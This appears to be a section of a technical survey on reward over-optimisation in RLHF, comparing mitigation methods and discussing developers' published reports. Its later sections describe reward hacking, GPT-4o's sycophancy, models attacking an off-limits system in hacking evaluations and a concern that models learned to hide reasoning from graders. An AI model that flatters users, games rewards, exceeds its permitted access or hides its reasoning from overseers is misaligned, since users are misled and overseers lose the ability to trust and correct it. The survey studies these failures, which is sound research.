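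### A backup with a floor for unfamiliar tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, assume that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. They describe that data by a behaviour policy $\beta(a \mid s)$, the probability that token $a$ follows text $s$ in the reward model's training responses. A token is *supported* if this probability is above zero. BSPO's backup is

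$$\mathcal{T}_\beta Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,Q(s',a') & \text{if } \beta(a\mid s) > 0\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad Q_{\min} = \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward. The backup is unchanged for supported tokens, and every other token has the value of receiving the lowest reward forever. SVR, the method for offline robot learning described earlier, treats unfamiliar actions in much the same way.

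Suppose a response has two tokens, the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$, and the lowest possible reward is −1, so $Q_{\min} = -10$. The first token is A or B. After A, the only option is to stop, with a reward of 1. After B, the policy can stop with a reward of 0.6 or add an emoji that never follows B in the data. The emoji's true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it at 3. At first the policy gives each of its options equal probability.

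| Policy | Ordinary backup: A, B | BSPO: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.9, 1.62 | 0.9, −4.23 |
| Best action in every state | 0.9, 2.7 | 0.9, 0.54 |

With the ordinary backup, the policy chooses B and the emoji and receives a true reward of 0, while with BSPO it chooses A. BSPO's first estimate for B is much too low because half of it comes from the emoji. Once the policy stops choosing the emoji, the estimate rises to the correct value of 0.54.

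Dai and colleagues prove that this holds generally. The new backup is a contraction, so repeated sweeps converge. A supported token's value never exceeds its ordinary value, and the two are equal once the policy uses only supported tokens. Repeatedly replacing the policy with one that picks the highest-valued token everywhere improves it until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

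The proofs assume that $\gamma$ is below 1, that the values and $\beta$ are exact, and that in every state the policy can pick the best token under the proxy reward. The guarantee therefore helps with the true reward only if the reward model is accurate on supported text.

### Testing whether support predicts accuracy

To check that assumption, Dai and colleagues collected responses that a policy produced during ordinary PPO training. They paired each one with the starting model's response to the same prompt and tested whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response. When the new response contained only supported tokens, the proxy's accuracy was 75.91 per cent, about the same as on its test set. When it contained an unsupported token, accuracy fell to 58.10 per cent. Accuracy fell from 71.56 to 62.25 per cent in one repeat run and from 74.81 to 59.01 per cent in another.

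The gap appeared in every run, but its cause is less certain. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had had longer to find the reward model's errors. Longer responses are also more likely to contain at least one unsupported token. Comparing responses of equal length from the same stage of training would show whether lack of support itself contributes to the gap.

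### BSPO against five other methods

The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, which labelled 30,000 pairs for training the proxies. The three proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each had one output for the score and another for next-token probabilities, so BSPO needed no extra network to measure support. The policy was Alpaca-7B.

Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with five methods:

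- PPO without a KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near a level chosen from trial runs
- an ensemble of four reward models under the variance rule
- the same ensemble under the worst-case rule.

With all three proxies, BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended highest, while most of the other methods over-optimised. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low under BSPO and rose sharply in the runs that over-optimised. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already declined. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near its target, but this did not keep the gold score stable.

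In another test, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the dataset's original preference labels and used GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 updates, BSPO beat the starting model in 61.5 per cent of comparisons, the worst-case ensemble in 51.8 per cent and PPO in 46.8 per cent.

### Limits of the support rule

A language model gives every token some probability, so a learned $\beta$ is never exactly zero. Dai and colleagues therefore treat a token as unsupported if its probability is at most 0.0001. Thresholds down to 0.000001 worked about as well, but training improved more slowly at 0.001 and at 0.0000001. A high threshold can exclude a rare but correct word, such as a technical term, and a low one can allow text that is rare in the reward model's training data.

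The rule also checks tokens one at a time. If every token in a 500-token response has a probability of 0.01, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-1000}$ but still counts as supported. A policy could therefore combine familiar phrases into a response unlike anything in the data.

With a lowest reward of −10, the formula for $Q_{\min}$ gives −100 at $\gamma = 0.9$, −1,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and no finite value at $\gamma = 1$, the usual choice for language models. But a response receives only one learned reward, so its return from that reward cannot be below −10. Dai and colleagues set the floor at −15, and floors between −10 and −25 gave similar results.

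PPO's advantage estimate also limits BSPO, which changes the critic's targets but still lets the reward model's final score enter the estimate directly. The critic's value estimate after a token has a weight of only $\gamma(1-\lambda)$ in that token's advantage. At $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a floor of −15 instead of a value of 0 lowers the advantage of an isolated unsupported token by 0.75. For the first token in a run of 20 unsupported ones, the reduction is about 9.6. At $\lambda = 1$ there is no reduction, because the critic is then only a baseline. BSPO therefore depends on bootstrapping, but Dai and colleagues do not list $\lambda$ among their training settings.

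BSPO does not correct errors on supported text. If the reward model in the example scored stopping after B at 1.5 instead of 0.6, B would have a value of 1.35 and the policy would choose it. Such errors are common, since the proxy ranked about a quarter of the supported responses wrongly. BSPO could also fail to prevent the excess of lists that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, because their preference data contained some lists.

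### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

The most widely used conservative objective adds a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. In the gold-model experiment, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

A standard inequality explains when staying close to $\pi_0$ limits the damage. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to the size of the reward error. It also holds for the signed error $e$, and for any $c > 0$ it reads

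$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\,c\,e(x,y)}\big]\Big]$$

If the errors under $\pi_0$ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best choice of $c$ gives an upper bound of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on how much the policy's responses are overrated on average. With $\sigma = 1$ and a KL divergence of 10 nats, the bound is about 4.5 points.

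If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve, the last term is infinite for every $c$ and the inequality gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case the proxy reward can be arbitrarily large while the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

The construction raises the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The table gives the resulting KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats, for $c = 5$. It covers a heavy tail, where the starting policy's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and then a light tail, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

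| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.26 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.005 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.00007 | 5.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can gain 5 points with almost no penalty by producing an extreme response once in 200,000 attempts. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change in policy cannot raise it noticeably. The proxy reward then grows without limit while the true reward stays near its starting value. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

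They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption because padding an answer, for example, can raise the error and lower the quality at the same time. A light tail therefore does not rule out ordinary over-optimisation.

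Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly normal, but its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for the chat model's responses, but the chat model would almost never produce it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and increase the KL divergence from the chat model by 13 nats.

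These reward models therefore appear to be light-tailed. This is good evidence, but not proof, that their errors are light-tailed too, since only the score is visible. Kwa and colleagues also note that their proof uses just one family of high-scoring policies, which training with a fixed penalty may never find. They consider the failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, though a bounded reward prevents it.

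### Limits on the states a policy visits

In control tasks, a penalty on the change in each action can stay small even when the states the system reaches change a lot. Suppose a robot leaves a safe area with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns, and training raises this probability to 0.01. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.014 nats per step, but the chance that the robot leaves within 100 steps rises from 10 to 63 per cent.

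The *occupancy measure* captures this difference. It is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

A policy's return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times its average reward under this measure. The extra reward error that a trained policy collects, compared with the starting policy, is therefore

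$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_\pi(s,a) - d_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)\,e(s,a)$$

If the errors are bounded, limiting the difference between the two measures directly limits this sum. In the example at $\gamma = 0.99$, the share of time outside the safe area rises from 9 to 50 per cent. If the proxy reward is 0.1 too high at every step there, the robot collects about 4 more points of false reward.

According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective and proposed limiting the occupancy measure instead. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL divergence between occupancy measures is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors.

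Occupancy limits probably matter less for language models. The state is the entire text so far, so two policies that reach the same final states with the same probabilities also produce the same distribution of responses. A KL penalty summed over all the tokens of a response already measures how far that distribution has moved. In the robot example, the sum over 100 steps is about 0.9 nats, which is much easier to notice than 0.014.

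### Imitation as a defence against the worst reward model

A different approach is to choose a policy that does well even if the reward model is wrong in an unfavourable way. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an imaginary adversary picks the reward model after seeing the policy. The adversary tries to give the policy's responses low rewards but is penalised for fitting the human comparisons badly, so it can lower rewards freely only where the comparisons provide little evidence.

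Liu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this contest reduces to a simple training loss. Their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), adds an imitation term to the DPO loss:

$$\text{RPO loss} = \text{DPO loss} + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the term and $y_0$ is a response that the data covers well, usually the one the annotator chose.

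They illustrate the effect with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contains one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second response has zero probability, so the policy can give the first and third a probability of one half each. The imitation term is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$ for that policy and 0 for one that always gives the first response. Adding this term therefore removes the ambiguity that Rafailov and colleagues identified as a cause of over-optimisation in direct alignment.

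The theory bounds how far the learned policy's true reward can fall short of that of any other policy the data covers. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons and grows with the square of a measure of how poorly the data covers the other policy. RPO can therefore do about as well as the best policy the data covers, but it is not guaranteed to find a better one outside that range.

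In tests by Dai and colleagues, DPO beat Alpaca-7B in 65.9 per cent of comparisons and RPO beat it in 70.6 per cent. Against BSPO, DPO won 26.3 per cent and RPO won 29.7 per cent. RPO's imitation term helped, but BSPO's lead over RPO cannot be attributed to its backup alone, because BSPO could also explore new responses during training.

### Hedging against regret

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) maximises the reward a policy would earn under the worst plausible reward model. Wang and colleagues argue that this makes the policy too cautious. Their alternative, distributionally robust regret optimisation (DRRO), minimises the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the policy's reward and the highest reward available under the same reward model.

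For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy reward of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. Suppose the true rewards may differ from the proxy by a total of up to $\delta$ across all responses. The worst-case value and the worst-case regret are then

$$\sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i\big) - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i$$

The table applies both formulas to three responses with proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, taking $\delta = 2$.

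| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Reward if the proxy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest proxy score | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| DRRO | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.75 |

DRO divides the probability equally between the first two responses because the worst case lowers the reward of whichever response is most probable. DRRO also hedges, but keeps more probability on the first. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO earns at least as much true reward as DRO whenever the proxy ranks the responses correctly. The theorem does not cover wrong rankings, which over-optimisation often involves.

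During training, DRRO adds a bonus to the proxy reward. The bonus is larger for responses that score well but have a low probability, and it grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. It keeps the policy from concentrating on a single answer, but it does not lower the score of an overrated response.

Wang and colleagues tested DRRO on a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, running each method five times without a KL penalty and averaging the results. With a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 85.7 per cent of pairs, the peak gain in gold score was 1.43 for DRRO, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for DRO. With a proxy that agreed on 95.2 per cent, most methods did about equally well.

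These figures probably favour DRRO somewhat. Wang and colleagues chose its settings from a grid of trial runs and report using the gold model to set its initial budget $\delta$. The comparison also uses each method's highest gold score, which a developer could not identify, and omits how far the score fell afterwards.

### Discounting updates with fragile signs

The sign of a response's advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes SignCert-PO, which measures how much the reward model would have to change to reverse that sign. The method compares several responses to each prompt and uses no critic.

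A reward model's last layer multiplies a vector of activations $h$ by a set of weights $w$. Response $j$ has an advantage $A_j$, its score minus the group's average. If the weights change by a vector $u$, the advantage changes by $u^\top(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average activation vector. The smallest change that can reverse the sign therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

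SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the assumed size of the error in the weights. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their activations lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average. Dividing the advantage by the distance gives a $\Delta$ of 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage becomes 0.6 and the second becomes −1, so training makes the second response less likely even though its original advantage was positive. The method sets $\epsilon$ so that the sign flips for a fixed fraction of each batch.

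The table shows how often a gold judge preferred the trained policy's response over a human-written one. The first four columns are for summaries and the last two for general instructions. AdvPO is the last-layer uncertainty method described in the previous section.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B, instructions | Qwen 3B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
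| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Variance-penalised ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, with its largest gain for the smallest model. The researchers chose every method's hyperparameters by the gold win rate, and several results for the ensemble, BSPO and AdvPO come from a single run.

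SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr. GRPO. The method also cannot detect an error that the reward model has learned firmly. For example, if padding raises the score by a wide margin relative to the change in activations, the sign of the advantage is robust and training continues to reward the padding.

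### How the methods compare

The methods act at different points in training, and each can prevent some genuine improvement.

| Method | What it changes | Improvement it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The reward, through a cost for changing the policy | Good behaviour far from the starting policy |
| Occupancy limit | The policy's objective | Good behaviour in rarely visited states |
| BSPO | The critic's targets | Good responses with tokens rare in the reward data |
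| RPO | The policy's loss | Responses better than those in the data |
| DRRO | The reward, through a bonus | Full use of a correct ranking |
| SignCert-PO | The advantage | Correct updates that a small change in the weights would reverse |

No study has tested all of these objectives under the same conditions. BSPO and the variance-penalised ensemble were both tested by Dai and colleagues, by Wang and colleagues and in the SignCert-PO study. Each study reported the best overall results for its own method, and BSPO's results varied widely. BSPO clearly outperformed PPO in its original test, but in the test by Wang and colleagues its peak gold score was 0.96, compared with 1.20 for PPO. In the table above, it beat Dr. GRPO in four settings and did much worse in the other two.

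Differences in implementation may explain part of this. In Dai and colleagues' version, one network predicts both the reward and the support. Wang and colleagues used separate networks, and kept the original floor of −15 and threshold of 0.0001 even though their reward model was different. They also measured performance by the peak gold score, which doesn't reflect whether a method avoids a later decline, BSPO's main advantage in the original experiment.

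None of the three studies separates the effect of BSPO's backup from that of its rule for detecting unfamiliar text. With exact values, setting an unsupported token's value to $Q_{\min}$ is equivalent to ending the response at that token with a reward of $Q_{\min}$. Developers could therefore apply the rule to the reward, without a critic, by ending the response at the first unsupported token and scoring it −15. If that worked as well as BSPO, the benefit would come from recognising unfamiliar text rather than from changing the backup.

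## What reports of large training runs can show

Most of the experiments so far used small models and rewards chosen for research. Companies that build commercial models train at a much larger scale, and some have published accounts of rewards that went wrong. These accounts show that faulty rewards cause problems in real products. They are much less informative about the Bellman backup, partly because the companies often do not say whether training used a critic.

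### A learned reward that failed without a critic

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed reports of a large training run, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning model of that name. DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares whole responses and needs no critic. For mathematics, programming and logic, rules supplied the reward by checking answers or running code against tests. No rule can judge a piece of writing, so DeepSeek trained reward models for general requests.

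Guo and colleagues trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear average preference. They also kept the chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall, to limit bias towards long answers. They trained a second reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

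Despite these precautions, the helpfulness reward rose during training while performance on CodeForces, a programming-contest site, fell. Guo and colleagues call this reward hacking. They used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final model's second stage of reinforcement learning.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper names GRPO as the algorithm for DeepSeek-R1 but gives no separate settings for the run in which CodeForces performance fell. If that run also used GRPO, the failure did not involve a critic or a Bellman backup. This would match the smaller experiments in which over-optimisation occurred without either.

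However, the fall on CodeForces is weaker evidence of over-optimisation than a falling gold score. The reward model was trained to score helpfulness on non-reasoning questions, while CodeForces measures programming skill. General answers may have improved while programming got worse, which would be a trade-off between two goals. Human ratings of the general answers would show whether they improved.

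The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so an overrated summary also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

GRPO can also magnify small errors, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose 16 responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them higher than the rest by $\delta$. The advantage of that response is

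$$\frac{\delta - \delta/16}{\delta\sqrt{15}/16} = \sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$$

If a group's scores would tie except for one error, the size of that error cancels, so an error of 0.01 has the same effect as an error of 1. Real scores rarely tie exactly, but the result is similar whenever one error is much larger than the other differences in the group.

### Why DeepSeek avoided process rewards and critics

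Guo and colleagues used no learned rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks, because they had observed that neural reward models were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, whether the models scored individual reasoning steps or finished answers. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 training steps with programmed rewards for accuracy and format, and its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. They used learned preference rewards for only 400 training steps of the final model, DeepSeek-R1.

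They give three reasons for setting process reward models aside:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale.
- A model that scores steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources.

Process reward models did rank finished solutions well, but the benefit in large-scale training was small compared with the extra computation.

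Guo and colleagues give little published support for their claim that reward hacking is inevitable. They cite the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the reward model scored only finished responses. They show no training curves for their own attempt and do not explain how they combined the step scores or whether they used a critic. The problem may have come from adding up the step scores, where PURE later used the minimum instead, or from poor labels. Guo and colleagues caution that their failures do not rule the method out.

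Their reasons for avoiding a critic are more specific. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It also has to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, which is especially hard in long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

One comparison of PPO with GRPO used mathematics problems and a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$, the usual default, but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, such as how they apply the KL penalty, so comparing the two PPO runs is more informative. PPO's improvement at $\lambda = 1$ suggests that bootstrapping from the critic caused much of the gap.

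This result comes closer to isolating the effect of the backup than any other in the developers' accounts discussed here. But Guo and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics and did not specify the reward they used for this test. If a program checked the answers, the reward was probably close to correct, and the loss of accuracy came from value-estimation error. Repeating the comparison with the helpfulness reward model would show whether bootstrapping also worsens over-optimisation.

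DeepSeek also tried a tree search in which a learned value model guided each part of a solution. Guo and colleagues found it hard to train an accurate enough value model, which made it hard to improve the system over repeated rounds.

### Combining several reward signals

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

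OpenAI describes the training method only as reinforcement learning that makes highly rated responses more likely. It does not name the algorithm or say whether training used a critic.

Changing the weights of the reward signals is enough to cause such a failure, even in a single decision, where no value passes from one step to another. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer's total is $1 - 0.6w$ and the flattering answer's is $0.6 + 0.3w$. The flattering answer scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.44.

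OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback" (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). This probably refers to what the ratings measure, rather than to a discount factor that was too low. A user can rate a response immediately, but some of the harm from flattery may appear only after many conversations. Raising $\gamma$ within a response would not add that later harm to the reward.

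The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI suspects that changes which had each looked beneficial were harmful together. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

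OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### A reward error that spread to other prompts

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same problems that contained neither word. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the signal tended to score the outputs with these words higher.

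The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had applied the reward only to prompts with this personality, but during training creature words also became more common on prompts without it, by nearly the same proportion.

The Bellman backup alone cannot explain this spread. It passes reward only to earlier states that can lead to the rewarded one, and an ordinary prompt does not lead to a Nerdy one. But the same network responds to both kinds of prompt, so behaviour it learns on one can appear on the other.

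OpenAI describes a second route, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Some of these examples come from earlier models, and those used for GPT-5.5 contained many creature words. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. It does not explain how it built the signal, which may or may not have been a learned reward model, or say whether training used a critic.

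### When models exploit programmed tests

Some reports of reward hacking concern programmed tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats these tests as similar to learned reward models because both capture only part of what people want. For instance, a program that checks only the final answer gives sound and invented reasoning the same score if both reach the correct answer. But reports of models exploiting programmed tests do not show how a reward model's errors behave during training.

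OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an evaluation with a programmed test, in which models attempted very hard hacking exercises. They had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target system. OpenAI placed a second flag in a nearby system that was easier to break into but off limits. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4 per cent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The runs tested finished models outside training, so they don't show how the models learned to behave this way.

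OpenAI reports improving Astra's alignment at many stages, from the pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. Training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, but OpenAI does not name an algorithm or a critic in its general description of the training. Astra's better behaviour depended on the test. In simulated exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out attacks outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out.

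Passing reward backwards probably matters more in these exercises than in ordinary conversation. Breaking into a second system brings no reward until the model gets the flag, so the model learns to do it only if training gives the early steps credit for the later reward. A critic can provide that credit, and so can a critic-free method that rewards every step of a successful attempt. OpenAI's technical report on an incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face describes reward hacking as "a common problem in training and evaluations". OpenAI therefore probably has many examples it could use to study the effect of the backup.

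### Why the reports cannot isolate the backup

The table compares what the developers disclose about each case.

| Case | Faulty or exploited signal | Algorithm | Critic | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, helpfulness | Learned reward model | GRPO | None | Trade-off between helpfulness and programming |
| DeepSeek-R1, process rewards | Learned step scores | Not stated | Not stated | Poor step labels, the way of combining scores |
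| GPT-4o, sycophancy | User ratings combined with other signals | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Memory, newer data |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, creature words | Personality reward of undisclosed design | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Transfer between prompts, reused outputs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, hacking exercises | Programmed test, outside training | Not stated | Not stated | Pre-training data, other alignment training |

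Only the first case combines a learned reward with a known training algorithm, and that algorithm has no critic. So none of these reports documents a learned reward failing in a run known to use a critic.

Even with a full description of the algorithm, a model's final behaviour would not show whether a critic made over-optimisation worse. If the reward model overrates a flattering answer, that answer becomes more likely under both PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which does not. Isolating the critic's effect would require a second run that differed only in how it passed value back.

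The published cases are also unrepresentative. Users noticed the sycophancy and the goblins, which gave OpenAI a reason to explain them. If a critic's estimates diverge and ruin a run within hours, developers can restart it with different settings and never mention the failure. Failures caused by critics may therefore be more common than these reports suggest. Publishing a list of abandoned runs with their settings would help correct this bias.

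### What developers could publish

Developers could regularly measure three things on the same prompts during training: the critic's prediction at the start of a response, the proxy return the policy collects, and people's judgement of the response. Comparing the three would help separate value-estimation error from reward error.

People can provide the third measurement by comparing the new responses with the starting model's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a lead of $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ points. If the reward model scores the new responses 2 points higher, people should prefer them about 88 per cent of the time. If people prefer them only 60 per cent of the time, the true lead is about 0.4 points, and the reward model overrates the improvement by about 1.6 points. If the critic also predicts a gain of 2 points, leaving aside any KL penalty, it has learned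 the reward model's scores correctly, and the error comes from the reward model.

OpenAI's audit of creature words could also cover the critic, if training used one. Developers could record the critic's value estimate after each token of a response that contains "like a little goblin". If the estimate rises at "like a little", before the creature appears, it includes the false reward predicted for the words that follow.

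Matched runs like those proposed earlier for gold-model experiments would test the effect of the backup directly. DeepSeek's schedule is a convenient starting point because it uses learned preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. A developer could copy the model just before those steps, train the copies with PPO at different values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and have people compare the results at equal proxy reward.

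Changing $\lambda$ affects only how training estimates the return, so a lower true reward at $\lambda = 0.95$ than at $\lambda = 1$ would suggest that bootstrapping from the critic does harm. Lowering $\gamma$ also changes the goal, because later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$ gave a lower true reward than $\gamma = 0.99$, with $\lambda = 1$ in both runs, the harm would come from crediting early steps with late rewards, even without bootstrapping. Comparing values of $\gamma$ would be most useful for agents that collect rewards over many steps.

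The cost would be modest for a large company. Guo and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 cost \$82,000 in rented computing time, not counting DeepSeek-R1-Zero or the creation of fine-tuning data. Four full repeats would cost about \$330,000, plus the cost of a critic. Repeating only the last 400 steps would cost less.

Developers already publish some tests that vary a single factor. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. The reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

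OpenAI ran another such check after some of its graders accidentally saw models' private reasoning during training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave. The reviewer still thought there was a roughly 3 per cent chance that the training had taught models to leave concerning thoughts, such as power-seeking goals, out of their reasoning. Reward measurements alone could miss such effects, so comparisons of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ should also examine the trained models' behaviour.
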